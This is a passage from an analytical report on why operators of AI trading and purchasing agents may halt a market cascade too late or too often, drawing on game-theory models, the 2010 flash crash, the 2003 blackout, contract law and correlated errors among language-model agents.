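If the operators do know one another's costs, a small difference in those costs can in theory end the waiting. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, proved this for a group facing a job that is worth doing only within a limited time. Their examples include bystanders outside a burning building, who can rescue the person inside only if one of them goes in soon enough.

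Suppose halting first would cost $1 million for each of nine operators and $900,000 for a tenth, and the cascade stops doing damage at 1,000 seconds. The nine would not pay for a halt after 900 seconds, and the tenth would not pay after 910. If the cascade is still running at 900 seconds, the tenth operator knows that no one else will halt, so it halts immediately. The other nine can foresee this, so at any time after 800 seconds they would rather wait for the tenth, because less than 100 seconds of damage costs each of them less than $1 million. But then the tenth knows from 800 seconds onwards that no one else will halt, so it halts at 800 seconds instead. Repeating this reasoning moves the halt back about 100 seconds at a time, until the tenth operator halts at the start and the group loses only $900,000.

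The result would be the same with a one-dollar difference, which is a reason to distrust it. It requires every operator to know all the costs, to know that the others know them, and to trust the others to follow nine steps of reasoning during an emergency. With no time limit, the argument has no end point to start from, and for each operator there is an equilibrium in which that operator halts immediately. Bilodeau and Slivinski still consider the outcome from the time-limited case the most plausible. Other things equal, the operator that volunteers to halt is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient one, or the one that stands to benefit for longest.

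Levin reaches a similar answer by a less demanding route. Suppose two operators each lose $10,000 a second while they wait, and halting first would cost one $1 million and the other $2 million. If both gamble on when to halt, the operator with the lower cost halts at half the rate of the other, a version of the paradox in the unequal volunteer's dilemma. The result changes if each firm has a 1% suspicion that the other will never halt. That suspicion grows with every second that neither halts. The firm with the lower cost would be the first to conclude that it is on its own, so it has little to gain by holding out. Under Levin's formula, it halts at the very start 90% of the time.

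Fudenberg and Koh found that when firms can stop only themselves, a rival that will never halt gives them a reason to keep going. With a shared stop, such a rival is instead a reason to trigger it, because nobody can free-ride on that firm.

A marketplace could also impose a deadline, after which it picks one operator at random to bear the cost. Morath analysed this for two players. If halting first would cost each operator $1 million and the deadline is 10 seconds, neither halts voluntarily, because an even chance of paying is better than paying for certain. Each expects to lose $600,000, with $100,000 from the delay and $500,000 from the draw. If the deadline is longer than 50 seconds, the waiting game returns and each again expects to lose $1 million. A deadline therefore helps only if it is short, and it can't start running until someone has established that there is a cascade.

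Morath also found that a player may prefer not to learn its own cost. Suppose halting will cost each firm either $200,000 or $1.8 million, with equal probability, and the limit is 30 seconds. A firm that doesn't know its cost acts on the average, $1 million, and waits for the draw. If its rival has learned that its own cost is the lower figure, the rival does best to halt at once. On average, the uninformed firm loses $400,000 and the informed one $700,000. A legal department that deliberately avoids estimating the cost of a halt may therefore benefit its firm while harming the market.

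### Many unequal operators

A real marketplace would combine these complications, with many operators whose stakes are private and whose differences are partly visible. Li (2026) solved a model of this kind in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*. At most one player has a positive chance of acting at the start. From then on, at least two players might act at any time, while others may hold back until later and join one after another. Until it joins, such a player does nothing even if its private stake is as high as possible, because others are still likely enough to act soon.

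Among operators, this means small firms would wait for large ones to act first. The order depends partly on reputation. If two firms have the same range of possible stakes, the one that others think is more likely to have a high stake acts sooner, even if their true stakes are equal. The others expect it to act, so they wait longer, which gives it less reason to wait. A firm could therefore spend less on emergencies by appearing to have little at stake.

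In the simple model, the chance of a halt is the same in every second, but in Li's model it falls as time passes. The players with the most at stake act early, so those still waiting after a long silence probably care less. If nobody has stopped a cascade in the first minute, a halt is therefore less likely in the second minute than it was in the first. Even the arrival of a new player in the queue lowers the overall chance of a halt, because the players already in play reduce their own chance of acting by more than the newcomer adds.

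Li shows that in very large groups with equal costs and equal impatience, waiting destroys a fixed share of a halt's value to each player. That share equals the cost of acting divided by the highest value any player could place on a halt. If acting costs $1 million and the stakes go up to $10 million, the share is 10%. If some operators could have $100 million at stake, it is 1%. Raising the stakes of firms below the maximum may not help, because the others wait longer in response. When stakes are evenly distributed, the longer waiting exactly cancels the benefit.

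### Finding out one after another

All these models assume that everyone starts waiting at the same moment. In practice, one firm's staff might spot a cascade minutes before another's, without knowing who else has seen it. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models this kind of uncertainty among professional traders, who discover one by one that share prices are too high. None of them can tell whether they are among the first or the last to know. Those who stay in the market make money until enough traders have sold, and then prices collapse.

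A trader in the model keeps its shares until the risk of a crash exceeds the extra growth they earn divided by the fraction of their price a crash would destroy. If shares gain 2% a month more than a safe investment and a crash would take 40% of their price, the trader holds them until the monthly risk of a crash passes 5%. Because traders reach that point at different times, the bubble can continue long after they all know about it. Abreu and Brunnermeier cite Stanley Druckenmiller, a fund manager who knew that technology stocks were overvalued in 2000 and held them anyway: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

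Operators in a cascade are usually losing money, so most of them have less reason to wait than these traders. The valve supplier is an exception while its orders are growing. The model also requires a critical mass of sellers, so it fits a threshold rule better than a stop that one operator can invoke. An operator that notices a cascade early but needs two others to join its call for a stop may reasonably wait until they are likely to have noticed too.

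If one call is enough, an operator that notices a cascade early has a reason to act. If it is sure nobody else will notice for the next two minutes, it would lose $1.2 million by waiting, more than the $1 million cost of halting, so it halts at once. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, public news can cause a crash out of proportion to its content because it gives traders a common moment to sell. A public warning about a cascade would likewise help operators that need one another's calls. Under the one-call rule, though, the warning could cause a delay, because an operator that was about to act alone would learn that nine others could now act instead.

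## What happens to the firm that halts first while its rivals carry on?

This report has so far treated the first-halter cost as a single figure that each operator knows before it decides. A real firm would have to guess it, because it depends on how many customers leave, how much blame follows and which contracts the halt breaks. There is little direct evidence on these for AI agents. The best evidence on lost business comes from a stock exchange that slowed its trading in 2010. The case of a power company that failed to cut off its customers in 2003 shows how blame is assigned, and ordinary contract law covers much of the rest.

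### An exchange that slowed down alone

By 2010, more than 40 venues competed for orders in US shares, and most were fully electronic. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still combined computers with people. If a share price moved too far too quickly, the exchange switched that share from automatic trading to a short auction, in which a market maker (a dealer whose job is to keep buying and selling) looked for more orders before automatic trading resumed. Leibowitz (2010), then chief operating officer of the exchange's parent company, told a Senate subcommittee that this happened a few hundred times on a typical day and lasted seconds at most.

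Other exchanges did not have to slow down when the NYSE did. Federal rules generally stopped an exchange from ignoring a better price displayed elsewhere, but allowed it to ignore the NYSE's prices while the NYSE was in slow mode. A broker with shares to sell could wait for the auction or send the order to a computer that would fill it at once.

The most severe test was the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, described the sequence of events to the same subcommittee in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written jointly by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, gives more detail.

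| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:30 pm | NYSE slowdowns start to become more frequent than usual |
| 2:00 pm | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies is down about 1.5% |
| 2:42 pm | The index is down about 3.9% |
| 2:45:28 pm | The main market in share-index futures pauses automatically for five seconds, and prices there then rebound |
| 2:47 pm | The index reaches its low for the day, down 9.16%, which is not enough to trigger a halt in all share trading |
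| About 90 seconds later | The index has regained 543 points of its fall |
| Close | The index is down 3.2% |

The two agencies' final report, published that September, traced the steepest part of the fall to a mutual fund company. Its computer program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already volatile market.

During the worst minutes, the same share could trade at very different prices on different exchanges. Procter & Gamble had been trading above $60. Leibowitz testified that it never fell below $56 on the NYSE, but on electronic exchanges it fell as low as $39.37. Bids for the consulting firm Accenture, another NYSE-listed company, dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. The one-cent bids were "stub quotes", which dealers post only to meet a formal duty to quote a price and don't expect anyone to accept.

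### Did the slowdown cost the exchange its trade?

The NYSE gained market share during the crash even though it slowed trading, which would be expected to lose it business. It handled 14.6% of all trades between 2:40 and 3:00, compared with 11.7% in the previous 20 minutes. Leibowitz took this as a sign that many traders had chosen the slower market because they were under stress. He added that the exchange's own market makers had taken part more than usual.

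I don't think the figures support that much. Nasdaq's market share also rose, from 25.9% to 28.8%, although it had not slowed down. Both exchanges gained mainly because trading away from the exchanges shrank from 22.5% of all trades to 15.4%. According to the final report, dealers who normally fill small investors' orders themselves had started passing them on to the exchanges. The figures also cover all stocks, so they can't show how many orders left the NYSE in the stocks and seconds in which it was slow.

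People in the industry disagreed about whether the slowdown made the crash worse. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) argued that such a pause might calm a market with one dominant exchange, but the combined share of the NYSE and Nasdaq had fallen from 75% to about 50% in five years. It concluded that the slowdown had probably sped up the selling by sending orders elsewhere. The Trade, a trade publication, reported that this view was widespread. Noll (2010), a Nasdaq executive, told Congress that several events together caused the fall, including the slowdown, heavy selling of futures and a communications problem at another exchange.

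The NYSE replied that its auctions had attracted buyers and protected customers. Its best statistic was that none of the 20,761 trades that exchanges cancelled because of absurd prices had taken place on the NYSE. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NYSE traded only the securities it listed. About 70% of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share, and almost all of these funds were listed elsewhere. The CFTC and SEC calculated that nearly 83% of the affected securities did not trade on the NYSE at all, so its slowdowns could not have directly caused the collapse in those securities.

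The gap in Procter & Gamble's price fits both accounts. Sellers who stayed with the NYSE got at least $56, while those whose orders went elsewhere got $39.37, which may be partly because the NYSE's buyers were temporarily unavailable to them. The lower-priced trades stood, because the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, and Procter & Gamble had fallen by 36%. Schapiro left the question for further study. Even Leibowitz conceded that most of the benefit had gone to orders on his own exchange, and that a pause on one exchange could not stop panic on the others.

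In the best-documented case, the firm that slowed down first did not visibly lose trade, and some of the harm may have fallen on other firms' customers. The firm may even have gained commercially from its caution. When the NYSE later retired the mechanism to make way for a common rule, WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reported that the exchange had long used it as a selling point with investors and listed companies.

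An operator of AI agents would probably do worse than the NYSE did. In slow mode, the NYSE still displayed a price and accepted new orders, and it had staff ready to find buyers. A sales agent that has halted does none of these things, and a buyer's agent can ask another supplier for a quote within seconds. Suppose a sales agent takes 200 orders an hour at a profit of $100 each. A half-hour halt loses at most 100 orders, or $10,000. But if five of those buyers would have ordered once a week but instead use a rival for a year, the firm loses another $26,000. In that case, most of the loss depends on how easily buyers' agents switch back, which nobody has measured.

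### Blame for a disaster that did not happen

Power companies can stop a failing grid from collapsing by cutting off some of their customers, which engineers call shedding load. This reduces demand to what the remaining lines can carry. The customers who are cut off go without power, while everyone else on the grid benefits, including other companies' customers.

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines failed in FirstEnergy's territory in northern Ohio. By about 3:46 pm, the company and its neighbours had begun to realise that FirstEnergy's system was in danger. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) estimated that the only remaining way to avoid a blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. The amount needed was rising fast, and it may already have been too late. Nobody cut off any customers. At 4:06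 another major line failed, and the collapse spread uncontrollably.

The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. The cut that might have prevented it was between 2% and 4% of that demand. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Some areas had no power for four days.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported investigators' finding that FirstEnergy had not understood the state of its own system. For most of the afternoon, its staff were unaware of the danger rather than keeping quiet to protect themselves, so a promise of legal protection would have changed nothing. The 20 minutes after 3:46 are harder to interpret, because by then people had begun to see the danger but still did not act.

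The task force evidently thought that operators' fear of the consequences could matter. One of its 46 recommendations was to shield operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. It asked legislators and regulators to rule out lawsuits against them, and to say publicly that shedding load in this way is not a sign that the operator has failed. The public statement addresses harm to reputation, since an engineer who wins a lawsuit may still be known for cutting off Cleveland's power.

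If FirstEnergy had cut off 2,000 megawatts at 3:30 and this had worked, the record would show a large part of Cleveland without power on a summer afternoon and no wider collapse. Nobody in New York or Ontario would have known that the cut had spared them a blackout. The task force could estimate the necessary cut only because a disaster had led two governments to pay for a long investigation. A successful cut would probably have led to an inquiry into why FirstEnergy had turned the power off.

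The difficulty can be put in terms of probability. Suppose outsiders think there was a 20% chance that a cascade was under way when an operator invoked the stop. If the stop always works, calm follows whether or not the danger was real, so the calm tells them nothing and they still put the chance at 20%. If a stop ends only 90% of real cascades, then calm is slightly more likely after a false alarm. Their estimate becomes

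(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 18.4%

A good result therefore counts slightly against the operator who brought it about.

The decision to halt could still have been right. In the running example, halting costs $1 million and a cascade costs each operator $10 million. With a 20% chance of a cascade, an operator that expects nobody else to halt faces an average loss of $2 million if it does nothing, so it should halt. But the alarm will be false four times out of five. If the directors expect the blame for a false alarm to cost another $1.5 million in lost goodwill and management time, the average cost of halting rises to $2.2 million, and halting is no longer worth it.

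Operators that fail to act may also be blamed, as FirstEnergy was. But FirstEnergy's lines had failed first, and investigators could show what that one company should have done. If any of ten operators could have halted a cascade and none did, each can blame the other nine. If one of them had halted it, that operator would clearly have been responsible for the pause.

### When an agent stops in the middle of a deal

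An operator's contracts remain in force when it halts its agents. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed its terms. Under ordinary contract law, the operator's obligations after a halt depend on how far the deal had progressed.

| Stage when the agent stops | What its operator usually owes |
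|---|---|
| It has asked for a quote | Nothing |
| It has made an offer that is still open | Nothing yet, but the other side may accept before the operator withdraws the offer |
| It has made a contract, and delivery or payment is due later | Full performance on time, which staff may have to arrange by hand |
| Delivery or payment falls due during the halt | Compensation for losses caused by the delay, and the other side may be able to cancel if the deadline was essential |
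| The other side has already delivered or paid | The payment or the goods |

A firm that halts its agent can easily overlook its open offers. If a supplier's agent stops while its price list is still public, other firms' agents may keep accepting a price that the cascade has made badly wrong. An operator that wants to stop making contracts therefore has to withdraw its offers as well as stop its agent.

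Damages are meant to put the other party where it would have been if the contract had been performed. Suppose the valve supplier fails to deliver 1,000 valves at $50 each, and the pump maker buys them elsewhere for $58 each. The supplier owes $8,000. It also owes for any time the pump maker's assembly line stood idle, but only if that loss was foreseeable when they made the contract and the contract doesn't exclude such claims. The pump maker must take reasonable steps to limit its loss.

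For most goods, a half-hour halt would not make a delivery late, so the firm would owe little or nothing in damages. The risk is much greater where contracts set deadlines in minutes or seconds, as they can for payments, electricity and computing power. A firm whose agents have made thousands of such contracts may not know how much a halt would cost until the claims arrive.

The operator might argue that the cascade left it no choice. Many commercial contracts contain a *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. English law has no general rule of this kind, so whether the operator is excused depends on the clause's wording. New York's highest court held in *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987) that such a clause will ordinarily excuse a party only if it specifically includes the event. Few existing contracts are likely to mention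 a cascade among AI agents.

Even under a broadly worded clause, causation is a problem because the operator chose to stop. It can argue that other firms started the cascade and that halting was a reasonable response. A counterparty can answer that performance was still possible, and point to the rivals that carried on as proof. The first firm to halt is in the weakest position, because it is easier to argue that nobody could have performed once everyone else has stopped too.

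Courts have been unsympathetic to firms that had limited options but could still choose among them. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company operated five trawlers, one of them hired, and needed a government licence for each. The government granted only three, which the company assigned to other boats. It then claimed that the hire contract had ended because the hired trawler could not legally fish. The Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, made the company keep paying because it had chosen which boats to license. An operator that halts one customer's deliveries while still serving another might face the same objection.

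For sales of goods in the United States, section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it complied in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. To be excused under the same section, a seller that halted voluntarily would have to prove that an unexpected event made performance impracticable. Operators therefore have a reason to wait for a government order before halting. A competitor's stop signal sent through a private marketplace is not such an order, although the marketplace's terms might excuse members from their obligations to each other.

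All this is ordinary contract law, but it is untested for AI agents that stop to prevent a cascade. Courts might judge whether halting was reasonable by what the agent could observe, what its operator knew, or what a person would have known after looking at the logs. It is also unclear whether a firm could use a cascade as an excuse for halting if its own agent had contributed to it by following sensible instructions.

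The closest precedent concerns simpler software. In April 2017 a program that placed orders on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, stopped working because of an error by the exchange. Few other orders were available, so Quoine's system made forced purchases for two customers from a trading firm called B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that this was a breach of contract, because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew and intended when writing the software. That test is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, which chooses its steps as it runs.

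### When a lone halt makes things worse

The Quoine case also shows that stopping can do damage. The exchange's program stopped unintentionally, and without it, a forced buyer in that market would pay almost any price.

Whether a lone halt helps depends on what the agent was doing. In the valve market, each purchasing agent was adding to the backlog, so switching one off made the next round of orders smaller. If the supplier switched off its sales agent, the purchasing agents would turn to other suppliers, whose backlogs and quoted delivery times would grow, spreading the cascade to firms it had not yet reached. An operator looking only at its own logs might not know whether halting its agent would reduce the cascade or spread it.

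In a financial market, firms steady prices by being ready to buy when others are selling. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares a second and ten trading firms are each ready to buy 120, or 1,200 in all. If one firm pauses, the others can still buy 1,080. If a second pauses, they can buy only 960 and the price starts to fall. The fall breaches a third firm's safety limit, so it pauses too, and buying capacity drops to 840. Each firm has followed a prudent rule, as the purchasing agents did, but together they have reduced buying capacity when sellers needed it.

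Something like this happened on 6 May 2010. According to the agencies' final report, many trading firms had set their systems to pause automatically after unusually large price moves so that staff could assess the situation. Some staff worried that the price data was wrong or that their firm was close to its risk limits. Others feared that the exchanges would later cancel some of their trades, leaving them with only one side of a deal. Some firms came back with less generous prices or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely. The report concluded that one firm's withdrawal might make little difference, but many at once could cause a crisis.

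The earlier data were less clear-cut. The CFTC and SEC looked at the ten firms on each exchange that had been most active in supplying orders for others to trade against. As a group, these firms supplied more during the crash than before it. But the totals could hide large differences between firms, and they didn't account for price, so a firm willing to buy at half the previous price still counted as a buyer.

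The timing of the cancelled trades suggests that the withdrawals did harm beyond that caused by the selling. Only 300 of the 20,761 trades took place before 2:45, although prices had been falling steeply for several minutes. More than 16,000 took place in the next ten minutes, when the futures market had begun to recover. Many individual shares still lacked buyers after the main wave of selling had passed.

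These firms had not broken any rules. Schapiro said that they might have acted appropriately, since they could have judged from their risk models that the danger was too great. Some dealers had a formal duty to keep buying and selling, but others, including some of the fastest trading firms, had none. Most operators of AI agents also have no duty to keep their purchasing or sales agents in a market for the good of everyone else.

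Rivals may also mistake a pause for a breakdown. Shortly before the steepest part of the crash, Nasdaq and one of its sister exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the same group as the NYSE. The rules allowed this when an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Arca denied having any fault that justified it. An AI agent that gets no reply from a supplier is in a similar position, because it can't tell whether the supplier has halted for safety or crashed. Unless the halted agent can tell others why it stopped, they will probably go around it and carry on.

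### The crypto cascade of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges offer a more recent test, because they trade around the clock and have no common rule for pausing. On 10 October 2025, prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed to increase their bets. When a trader's collateral loses too much value, the exchange automatically closes the position, which often means selling into a falling market and pushing other traders past their limits. The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of these forced closures in 24 hours, more than on any previous day.

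dYdX, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, went down for about eight hours because of a software fault while other exchanges kept trading. Its customers could not close their positions while prices moved elsewhere. According to dYdX, its price data was out of date when trading resumed, so some trades and forced closures took place at the wrong prices. Its community then considered paying affected traders up to $462,000. For a firm that halts alone, restarting may therefore be as risky as stopping, because its agents can resume with market data that is hours old.

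Carrying on through a cascade can also be expensive. Trading continued on Binance, the largest exchange, but prices there diverged from those elsewhere. A token called USDe, designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar on other exchanges. Binance used its own prices to value customers' collateral, so it closed the positions of some customers whose collateral was worth far more elsewhere. It later paid about $283 million to compensate customers who had used USDe and two other tokens as collateral.

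Neither case shows what would have happened if a large exchange had deliberately paused. dYdX was too small for its halt to shift much selling to other exchanges, and a planned halt might have included a safer restart. A pause at Binance might have spared its customers some forced sales, but it would also have blocked customers trying to add collateral or get out while prices kept moving on every other exchange.

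## Could operators stop too often rather than too late?

Free-riding explains why operators halt late when they all know a cascade is under way and disagree only about who should bear the burden of ending it. In practice, each operator would have to judge from its own logs whether there is a cascade. If any operator can halt everyone, the most nervous one decides, and a large group nearly always includes a nervous operator. Such a group might stop too often even if every operator uses the signal in good faith.

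The dollar figures and error rates in this section are also invented. The evidence on false alarms comes from other fields, such as railways and volcano monitoring. The evidence on AI comes from language models answering questions, not from agents watching a cascade.

### The most worried operator decides

When each member of a group can act alone and follows its own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, even if every member wants only what is best for all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces this problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, with the example of twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the planet cools for all of them.

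In their model, each of *N* members estimates the value of an action with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one member mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One member alone would wrongly act 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%, even if no member is biased. The outcome depends on the group's highest estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows, although the average estimate gets closer.

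Calling a halt is an action that one operator can take alone. It can also block something that needs everyone's consent, as when one of the five permanent members vetoes a United Nations Security Council resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as mathematically the same. They add that the unilateralist's curse is milder when an action can be undone, so it should be milder for a thirty-minute pause, although the lost trade may not come back.

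The model's assumption that members care only about the common good fits operators badly, because an operator looks after its own interests. Those interests may lead it to halt later or sooner than the group would like.

### When is a halt worth its cost?

In the running example, a cascade costs each of ten operators *b* = $10 million unless someone halts it. Let *c* = $1 million now stand for everything a halt costs the operator that calls it, including its own lost trade. An operator that expects nobody else to call a halt should call one when the chance of a real cascade exceeds *c*/*b*, or 10%.

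The group has more to gain from a halt, because a cascade would cost all ten operators $100 million together. It may also have more to lose, because a halt interrupts everyone's business. If a halt costs each of the other operators *k*, the group should halt when the chance of a cascade exceeds

(*c* + (*n* − 1)*k*) / (*nb*)

| Cost of a halt to each of the nine others | Cost to all ten | Group should halt above | A lone operator, halting above 10%, acts |
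|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | 1% | Too late |
| $200,000 | $2.8 million | 2.8% | Too late |
| $1 million | $10 million | 10% | At the right point |
| $2 million | $19 million | 19% | Too soon |

The two thresholds are equal when a halt costs the other operators as much, on average, as it costs the caller. A firm with few orders one afternoon might call a halt too soon if its rivals are in their busiest hour. Blame and legal claims fall mainly on the caller, which encourages it to wait longer.

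Free-riding raises the operator's threshold further. Suppose a firm has no trade to lose in a pause, so its $1 million cost of halting consists entirely of blame and claims. If it thinks a rival would call a halt in half of all real cascades, its own call is needed only half the time, so it waits until the chance of a cascade reaches 20%. This lengthens an already harmful delay if the group should halt at 2.8%, but if the group should wait for 19%, it happens to correct the firm's tendency to halt too early almost exactly.

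### How false alarms add up

Suppose each operator has an independent 1% chance of mistaking a harmless market disturbance for a cascade and calling a halt. Ten operators would then produce a false alarm in 9.6% of harmless disturbances, and a hundred operators in 63%. With one such disturbance a day, a market of ten operators would close unnecessarily about every ten days.

A threshold rule sharply reduces false alarms. If two of the ten operators must call for a stop, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.4%, or roughly one every eight months. A hundred operators would need a threshold of five to match that rate, because at least two of them would call for a stop by mistake 26% of the time.

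Waiting for a second operator's call delays the stop. Suppose each of ten operators takes ten minutes on average to notice a real cascade, independently of the others. On average, the first notices after one minute and the second 67 seconds later. If each operator loses $10,000 a second, those 67 seconds cost the group about $6.7 million, even if every operator calls as soon as it notices.

Waiting for a second call is worthwhile only if real cascades are rare enough relative to harmless disturbances. If a halt costs the group $2.8 million, requiring two calls is better only when there are more than about 26 harmless disturbances for every cascade. If a halt costs $19 million, four per cascade are enough. This calculation leaves out the strategic problem with threshold rules, that operators may stay silent because they expect too few others to call.

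### Ten agents with one model

The arithmetic so far assumes that operators make mistakes independently. That assumption is doubtful if their agents do the monitoring and run on the same language model, because copies of a model tend to misread a situation in the same way.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between any two agents' errors, *ρ*, was about 0.70, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical mistakes. The number of independent forecasters that would be worth as much as *N* such agents is

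*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

For ten agents this comes to about 1.4. Their market was right 68% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70%, and raising the number of agents to 40 made no difference. The training stage that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer was part of the cause. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

To see how this could affect a stop signal, suppose that with probability *ρ* all ten agents reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and that otherwise they judge independently. Each agent raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless disturbances, as before, and misses 20% of real cascades.

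| | Independent errors | *ρ* = 0.4 | *ρ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, one call needed | 9.6% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| False alarm, two calls needed | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| All ten miss a real cascade | 1 in 10 million | 8% | 14% |

Under the one-call rule, a shared model makes false alarms rarer, because the agents' mistakes coincide instead of accumulating. But requiring a second call adds less protection than it appears to. At a correlation of 0.7, even a rule that required all ten calls would leave a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The change in missed cascades, shown in the last row, is much larger. Ten agents that seem independent can miss a cascade almost as often as one agent would, so a shared model makes stopping too late the greater danger.

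Using different models helps, but only to a limited extent. When Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers, the correlation between them was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 in the size and direction of their errors, although some of the answers may have been in the training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is, and recommends testing how the models behave.

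None of these figures carries over directly to cascades. Begin and colleagues used questions about popular misconceptions, which any model trained on the internet may get wrong in the same way. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much excess agreement one finds depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one compares. Operators using entirely different models could also make the same mistake if they all relied on the same faulty price data.

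### What a rival's silence means

An operator that knows about the curse can allow for it. Under the one-call rule, its call matters only if nobody else calls, so it should ask what it would believe if all the others had looked and stayed silent. Careful auction bidders reason the same way. They win only when everyone else thought the item was worth less, so they bid below their own estimates.

Suppose one disturbance in a hundred is a real cascade, and the operators make independent errors at the rates given above. An operator whose monitoring system raises an alarm should put the chance of a cascade at 45%, well above its 10% threshold. But if each of its nine rivals would have called a stop after an alarm of its own, and none has done so, the chance is less than one in a million.

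Free-riding makes that silence much less informative, because a firm that has seen nothing looks the same from the outside as one that is waiting for another firm to call. In the volunteer's dilemma, each of ten operators calls only 23% of the time even when it knows there is a cascade. If rivals whose alarms have gone off call at that rate, their silence lowers the chance of a cascade from 45% to 12%, which is still high enough to justify a halt.

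If every operator stayed silent because the others were silent, their silence would not be evidence of safety, and each should go back to trusting its own alarm. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies earlier work on jury voting to this circular reasoning and finds an equilibrium in which people act on their own evidence only some of the time. Suppose 15 people each judge an action correctly 75% of the time, and the action is as likely to be good as bad. If they all follow their own impressions, a harmful action goes ahead 99% of the time. In the equilibrium, each person with a favourable impression acts only about 15% of the time, so a harmful action goes ahead 43% of the time and the group fails to take a good one 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in just 2% of cases, so careful reasoning weakens the curse but works much less well than pooling information.

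Waiting is another way to learn more. Suppose the operator at 45% could know for certain whether the cascade was real by waiting one minute, and each firm would lose $10,000 a second if it was. On average, waiting would cost the operator about $270,000 but save it $550,000 by avoiding a needless halt, so it would wait. The average cost to the group would be $2.7 million. If a false alarm costs the group $2.8 million, waiting would save it only $1.5 million on average, so the group would do better to halt immediately. If a false alarm costs $19 million, waiting would be well worth it. An operator that waits for better evidence may therefore be acting in its own interest but too slowly for the group.

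Someone also has to gather the evidence. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) models effort to acquire information as a contribution to a public good, much like volunteering. If one firm's engineers can find out whether the valve orders are genuine and the other firms will hear the answer, each firm has a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

### Asking the others, or letting one decide

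Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to counter the curse. Members can share their evidence and reasoning, allow for the curse in their own judgement, or defer to the group whatever they privately believe. For the second, they calculate how far a member's estimate should exceed zero before the member acts. Where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, this threshold is 0.54 for a group of two and 1 for a group of four. A member would need to know the size of the group and how reliable the others are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could make this adjustment in practice.

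Sharing evidence is slow for people, but agents could answer a yes-or-no poll in well under a second. *Why Do Committees Work?* reports an experiment in which committee members each received a private clue, sent the others a one-word message and then voted. They made better decisions than theory predicted because their messages were truthful. Rival firms might be less candid if reporting an alarm and then not halting could later be held against them. Ten copies of one model would also mostly give the same answer.

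Deference could mean holding a vote or letting one member decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the second option with a rule that only the tallest person may act. In their model this rule does nearly as well as the calculated thresholds, although it exposes the group to that one person's errors. It would also keep operators from waiting for each other, because only one firm could call a halt. With the error rates above, the false alarm rate would fall from 9.6% to 1%, but the group would miss one real cascade in five. The designated firm would still use its own 10% threshold unless the others gave it a reason to use theirs.

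### Does anyone still listen after the tenth false alarm?

A high false alarm rate can be worth accepting. Nesse (2018) explains in *The smoke detector principle* why the body so often produces pain, vomiting or anxiety when there is no danger. These responses do little harm compared with the harm they occasionally prevent, so a well-adjusted system produces many that turn out to be unnecessary.

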